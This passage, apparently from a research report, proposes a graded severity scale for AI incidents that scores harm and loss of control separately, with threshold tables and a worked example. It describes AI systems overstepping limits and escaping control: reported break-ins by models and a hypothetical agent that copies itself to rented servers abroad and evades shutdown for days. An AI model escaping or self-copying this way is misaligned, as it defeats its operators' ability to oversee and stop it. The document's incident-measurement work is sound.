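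The scoring has some inconsistencies that an outside assessor might have caught. The team discarded the Israeli targeting systems as military, although the framework's second criterion excludes no domain. They considered this case potentially the most severe of all, and under the written rule it would probably have escalated. Psychological harm from chatbots is rated below Level 4 in every category in the main text, but has a combined Level 4 in the appendix. That incident escalates under either rating, but in a closer case the difference would determine whether it escalated.

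The test also lacked an independent judgment of which of the ten AI incidents mattered. When Edelstein and colleagues tested the health regulations, three experts judged which events had mattered, so it was possible to count the misses and false alarms. Without this, the team's claims about missed AI incidents rest on their reading of the laws and on plausible examples. That is reasonable evidence that the gaps exist, but not of how many incidents fall into them. The team finished the test in April 2026, three months before OpenAI and Anthropic began disclosing break-ins, and their only loss of control case was a blog post.

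## How could a graded scale be built from these conventions?

A graded scale could borrow thresholds for deaths, money and time from disaster databases, accident regulators and emergency managers. Some of them also have rules for correcting a grade later. None has a threshold for how firmly a system has escaped control, so anyone building a scale for AI has to invent one. The best design probably scores harm and control separately and doesn't add the two scores together.

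### What gets a grade

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) strictly defines loss of control for AI agents. The agent must take an action its operator hasn't authorized, the action must change something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard may interrupt the change. An agent that only plans a break-in, or attempts one that a firewall blocks, doesn't meet the definition. Auditors can apply this definition from logs without guessing what the agent intended, but it excludes blocked attempts, which are useful warnings. A register could include them with a control score of zero, so that researchers can find them but they don't inflate the total.

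A designer must next choose what counts as one event. Counting per victim, per country, per run of the model or per cause can produce very different totals. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts among US users, or failed to discourage them. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Some entries were about one person, while others were based on warnings or company statements about many users.

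Loss of control events are best counted by cause. Everything that one system and its copies do would be one event, however many countries it reaches. Separate incidents with the same root cause could keep their own grades and also get a grade as a group if they occur within six months, the window used in the EU's financial rules. This would make it harder for a company to split a large incident into several small ones. But investigators may need weeks to establish the cause, so early counts will often be too high.

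### Separate scores for harm and control

A single score can't distinguish a costly outage that engineers fix in an hour from a harmless program that nobody can stop, though it is easier to put in a headline. Apollo Research recognized this problem when it defined severity and persistence separately, but it then used the same sum of money for both.

Control is harder to measure than harm. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on an expert meeting on grading the risk from AI systems in advance. They consider the severity of loss of control difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Where numerical estimates are unworkable, they suggest choosing a harmful scenario, making its full realization the top tier and using partial versions for the lower tiers. This approach would suit a control score because a scenario in which a system escapes, spreads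 and defeats every attempt to stop it has observable steps, most of which can happen before anyone gets hurt.

### Deaths, people, money and services

A harm score needs a threshold for each type of harm at each level, because an AI incident may kill people, cut off water or electricity, or cost money. A scale that puts ten deaths and $100 million in losses at the same level treats them as equally severe, whether or not its designer intended that.

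It's better to choose the exchange rate between deaths and dollars openly and keep it the same at every level. At US regulators' value of roughly $10 million per death, several existing thresholds are consistent. EM-DAT's threshold of ten deaths matches the $100 million that DHS used for floods and earthquakes, and a proposed Illinois bill pairs 100 casualties with $1 billion.

The size of the steps is a matter of convenience. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has six levels of harm, with upper limits calculated by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (in which each number is the sum of the previous two). Before rounding, the first four limits are 21, 714, 39,270 and about 3.5 million. The widening steps are meant to reflect how the effects of AI can cascade through society, but there is no obvious reason for them to follow this sequence. Tenfold steps would be easier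 to remember and no more arbitrary.

Gomez and colleagues would also adjust severity for vulnerable victims, such as children or people with psychosis. There is a good legal case for this, but it makes the grade depend on another judgment. A separate field would record who was harmed without adding that judgment to the grade.

### Why nobody should add the scores

A risk matrix is a table of likelihood against severity, in which each cell has a priority such as "high" or "low". A scale that merged harm and control into one grade would work in much the same way, so it would share many of the faults researchers have found in risk matrices.

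The basic problem is that levels are ordinal, as Krisper (2021) explains in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Levels rank events but don't show how far apart they are, so adding or multiplying levels has no defined meaning. Level 4 is worse than Level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication is especially dangerous if the scale includes a zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. An AI system with a harm score of 0 and a control score of 5 would get 0, the lowest possible grade, even though nobody can stop it. Adding the scores would give it a 5, the same as a catastrophic failure with a harm score of 5 and a control score of 0, which anyone could easily have stopped.

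Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a matrix separates low from high at a probability of 50% and a loss of $50 million. A hazard with a 45% chance of causing a $30 million loss is low on both measures. A hazard with a 15% chance of causing a $60 million loss is high on one, so it gets the higher priority, even though its average loss is $9 million and the first hazard's is $13.5 million.

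Cox found that such errors can make a matrix worse than random when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when likelier hazards tend to be milder. Harm and control may be related similarly. Responders will catch some very persistent systems before they do damage, while some of the costliest failures, like the CrowdStrike outage, will be easy to stop.

Dividing up events differently can also reverse a ranking. In an example Krisper takes from Cox, one source spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the first source medium and the second high, because each small spill is negligible. Yet the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. An AI agent that stole $50 from each of a million bank customers would look trivial if every theft counted as a separate event.

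Critics of risk matrices disagree about the remedy. Krisper would replace them with numerical ranges and probabilities. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, review less drastic changes, including a proposal to plot hazards on continuous scales, with a box around each to show the uncertainty. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* still recommends matrices for getting a quick view of the most significant issues.

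Good labels also make a scale easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested different matrix designs on 2,699 people in two online experiments. Matrices were not always better than a paragraph of text. When each level was several times larger than the last, people understood the matrix better if its labels grew at a similar rate (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than if they ran from 1 to 5. On an AI scale, readers might add such labels up. Writing each level's threshold next to it would be safer, and the experiments gave some support for putting more detail on the axes.

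*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gave each severity level a numerical weight and added up the weights of self-driving vehicle incidents for each month. The number of incidents had stabilized, but the weighted total was rising, with a p-value of 0.078, which misses the usual standard of 0.05. Different weights might have strengthened the trend or removed it. Publishing the number of incidents at each level instead would avoid the need to choose weights.

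The simplest rule for the harm score is to use the highest level reached in any category, as China's accident grades and the nuclear scale do. But this rule can understate harm that is spread across categories. Suppose the thresholds for Level 3 are ten deaths, 1,000 people in need of immediate help, or $100 million in costs. An incident that kills nine people, leaves 900 in need of immediate help and costs $90 million would stay at Level 2. Yet the scale treats these thresholds as equivalent, so the total harm is equivalent to 27 deaths. Gomez and colleagues encountered this problem with the sexualized images made with Grok and with psychological harm from chatbots, both of which reached Level 3 in several categories but Level 4 in none.

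A designer could convert all harms into dollars and add them up before assigning a level. The arithmetic would be valid because deaths and dollars are quantities, unlike levels. But every grade would then depend on the dollar value given to a death, and DHS refused to convert deaths into dollars. Using the highest level reached on any one measure, and publishing the separate figures, is cruder but easier to check.

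### Absolute figures and fixed prices

Relative thresholds, such as damage per resident or damage as a share of national income, are better for identifying places that need help, but absolute thresholds make incidents easier to compare because the same loss gets the same grade everywhere. Absolute thresholds also suit events spread across several countries. An AI scale should therefore use absolute thresholds, with a separate note if the damage exceeds some share of a country's income.

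Neither kind of threshold can show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count of incidents depends on how often people report them, how widely people use AI and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. To measure the last of these, analysts should divide the harm by the amount of use, where they can estimate use. The grade shouldn't depend on the amount of use, because a death is no less serious if the system has a billion users.

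Sums of money also need a fixed price year. If the scale uses 2025 dollars and prices rise by 40% by 2037, a $140 million loss in 2037 counts as $100 million. Unlike the method behind the list of US billion-dollar disasters, converting new losses this way keeps them comparable with old ones without changing the old entries.

Krisper gives energy labels as an example of a scale that isn't fixed. The EU graded appliances from A to G, but had to add A+, A++ and A+++ as appliances became more efficient, and then rearranged the whole scale. An appliance could get a different letter while using the same amount of electricity. If a register stores the deaths and financial losses behind each grade, people can regrade old incidents whenever the levels change.

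### Grading before anyone is hurt

A scale can grade harmless events by counting the remaining safeguards, or it can list a few events that always matter, such as a case of smallpox. The list is more practical for AI, because outsiders rarely know how many safeguards a developer had.

A control score reduces the need for such a list, because an escaped system gets a grade even if it has harmed nobody. One automatic rule still makes sense. If a model copies itself out of secure storage and can keep running without its operator, the event should start at a fairly high control score, however quickly the developer responds. The second condition excludes weak programs that would stop working by themselves.

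### Do different raters give the same grade?

The evidence that reviewers can rate incidents consistently is thin and not very encouraging. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten kinds of harm, making 100 ratings. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and larger disagreements count more heavily. It may be low partly because most incidents cause no harm in most categories, which gives a few disagreements a lot of weight. The same reviewers agreed more closely on the EU AI Act's risk levels, at 0.56, but that figure is based on only ten ratings.

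MIT then compared eight AI models with the grades the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or exceeded the human figure of 0.31 for severity. The models probably had an easier test than the humans, because discussion can remove mistakes and odd judgments from the grades. A model that matched the humans also wasn't necessarily reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three that most clearly beat the human figure for severity, but it was the least consistent when MIT ran it three times on the same incidents, averaging 69% across all the classifications. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%.

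*DisaBench* (2026) reports related evidence, though it studied prompts about disability, not incidents. Raters agreed well on the type of disability (0.858 on a similar scale) but only moderately on severity (0.43 to 0.56). The four raters' median harmfulness scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99). People may therefore agree on which of two things is worse but disagree on what severity level to give each.

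Reference cases would help raters agree. A rater who has ten past incidents with agreed grades can compare a new one with them and judge it, for example, worse than the third and milder than the fourth. Countable thresholds should also help, since Mylius found that ratings from the original version of MIT's tool differed from a human's more often in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones. None of these studies tested whether people agree about control, the half of the scale that matters most here, so nobody knows how consistently they would rate it.

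### Who grades, and when

The developer usually knows most about an incident, but it has a reason to choose a low grade. Caputo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that who sets risk levels is a political question, and that governments were leaving it to the leading AI companies. The developer could reasonably supply the facts and a provisional grade within a day or so, and an outside panel could confirm or change that grade after about 30 days, the Cyber Monitoring Centre's target for its own ratings. The panel should reopen a grade when important facts change, and keep every earlier version public with the date and reason for the change, so that people can tell whether incidents are getting worse or the panel is getting stricter.

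*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), based on more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about causes and the extent of harm. Goerlandt and Reniers describe a scheme that labels the evidence behind each risk as low, medium or high in uncertainty. A single condition, such as disagreement among experts, is enough for the "high" label. Nearly every serious AI incident would get that label, so it would convey little. Publishing a range, such as "Level 2 to 3", would be more useful.

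### How thresholds change what people report

A threshold with legal consequences can affect the numbers organizations submit. American hospitals and insurers must promptly tell the health department, HHS, about breaches of health data that affect 500 or more people. In its 2024 report to Congress, HHS said it had opened investigations into all of these breaches but only two of the smaller ones. Together, the smaller breaches affected 340,618 people.

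The available evidence is of too many breaches recorded right at the 500-person threshold, rather than just below it. Vanwyk, in *A Note About 500 Breach “Markers”*, a post for the software company Bluesight, describes dozens of breaches in the 2023 data with exactly 500 or 501 victims. Most seemed to be placeholders from organizations that knew they had passed the threshold but didn't yet know the real number. At the end of 2023, 53 of the placeholders were still there. Anyone who used those figures to grade severity would have underrated some of the breaches, possibly by a lot.

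Thresholds can also distort trends. Bennear (2008), in *The effect of reporting thresholds on inferences using environmental right‐to‐know data*, studied toxic chemical reporting in Massachusetts, where companies don't have to report a chemical if they make, process or use less than a set amount. When a factory drops just below that amount, its reported pollution falls to zero even if its actual pollution has barely changed. Bennear estimated that this error could affect up to 40% of the observed decline in reported releases.

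These cases suggest two precautions, though they don't show that organizations cheat and none of them involves AI. The minimum for entering an incident in a register should be well below the level at which a company faces an investigation or a shutdown, so that small changes don't remove incidents from the register. The form should also have a box for "not yet known", with a date by which the company must replace it with an estimate.

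### An illustrative scale

The two tables below illustrate one way these choices could fit together. Nobody has adopted or tested this scale. An incident gets the highest harm level for which it reaches any threshold.

| Harm | Deaths | People needing immediate help | Losses (2025 dollars) | Essential services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None known | No effect |
| 1 | None | Fewer than 100 | Under $10 million | Brief disruption |
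| 2 | 1 | 100 | $10 million | One organization's critical service fails for 24 hours |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | $100 million | A metropolitan area loses power for three hours |
| 4 | 100 | 10,000 | $1 billion | A whole country loses an essential service for 24 hours |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100,000 | $10 billion | Several countries lose power |

The threshold of one death comes from the EU AI Act and DHS's rule for dam failures, ten from EM-DAT, 100 from the fourth level of the MIT harm scale, and 1,000 from the top band of Britain's National Risk Register. The first threshold for people needing help also comes from EM-DAT. The three above it have no precedent, and each is ten times the one before.

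The $100 million and $1 billion thresholds come from DHS and have not been adjusted for inflation since 2011. Adjusting them would raise them by about 40%. The upper limit of MIT's fourth level is $10 billion. The $10 million threshold has only a loose precedent in the British register's tenfold cost bands. Among the service thresholds, 24 hours is the EU's duration limit for financial firms, and the three-hour blackout comes from DHS's 2015 update. The top threshold follows an example in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, but the national outage at Level 4 has no precedent.

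The control score also takes the higher of its two measures.

| Control | Who had to act to contain the system | Time from the first attempt to stop it until containment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, because a safeguard blocked the action | None |
| 1 | The developer or operator alone | Up to 2 hours |
| 2 | Other companies, such as those hosting the servers | More than 2 and up to 24 hours |
| 3 | One national government | More than 24 hours and up to two weeks |
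| 4 | Several governments | More than two weeks |
| 5 | Nobody knows how to contain it | No end in sight |

Grading by who has to act comes from Britain's emergency levels, but the steps for hosting companies and foreign governments are new. The two-hour and 24-hour limits come from FEMA's incident types. The two-week limit is a looser fit because it is the minimum time that the effects of FEMA's most complex incidents last. "Containment" means the same as it does for wildfires.

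A system that copies itself out of secure storage and can keep running unaided scores at least 3. The health regulations provide a precedent for acting on a single case, and the EU's Code of Practice provides one for reporting this event. Neither justifies the number 3, and Control 5 has no precedent.

If an event ends before anyone tries to stop it, as several of the Claude break-ins did, its control score should be "unknown" instead of zero.

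### One escape, four grades

Suppose an AI agent copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers in three countries. Nobody notices for four and a half days. The developer then spends 12 hours persuading the hosting companies to shut the servers down, which contains the agent at the end of the fifth day. The clean-up and lost business cost $40 million in 2025 prices, of which $30 million falls on a small country with a national income of $4 billion. Nobody dies, fewer than 100 people need immediate help, and no essential service fails.

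The losses put the event at Harm 2. The involvement of hosting companies and the 12 hours would each give it Control 2, but the rule on self-copying raises that to Control 3. The full grade is Harm 2, Control 3. An error of a factor of two in the cost estimate, in either direction, would not change the grade.

Now suppose the designer adds a relative threshold. The EU Solidarity Fund treats a disaster as major if damage exceeds either €3 billion in 2011 prices or 0.6% of the country's national income. Since €3 billion belongs at Harm 4 on this scale, damage above 0.6% of national income does too. The small country lost 0.75% of its income, so the event rises from Harm 2 to Harm 4. If the designer instead keeps only the absolute thresholds but drops the rule on self-copying, the event falls to Control 2.

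| Version of the scale | Harm | Control |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | 2 | 3 |
| With a relative threshold | 4 | 3 |
| Without the rule on self-copying | 2 | 2 |
| With both changes | 4 | 2 |

The original grade describes a moderate loss and a worrying escape, but with both changes the same five days would be graded as a major disaster that was fairly easy to stop. Two countries that made these choices differently could not combine their statistics by grade, though they could still compare the event if both published the $40 million, the 12 hours and the fact that the agent had copied itself.
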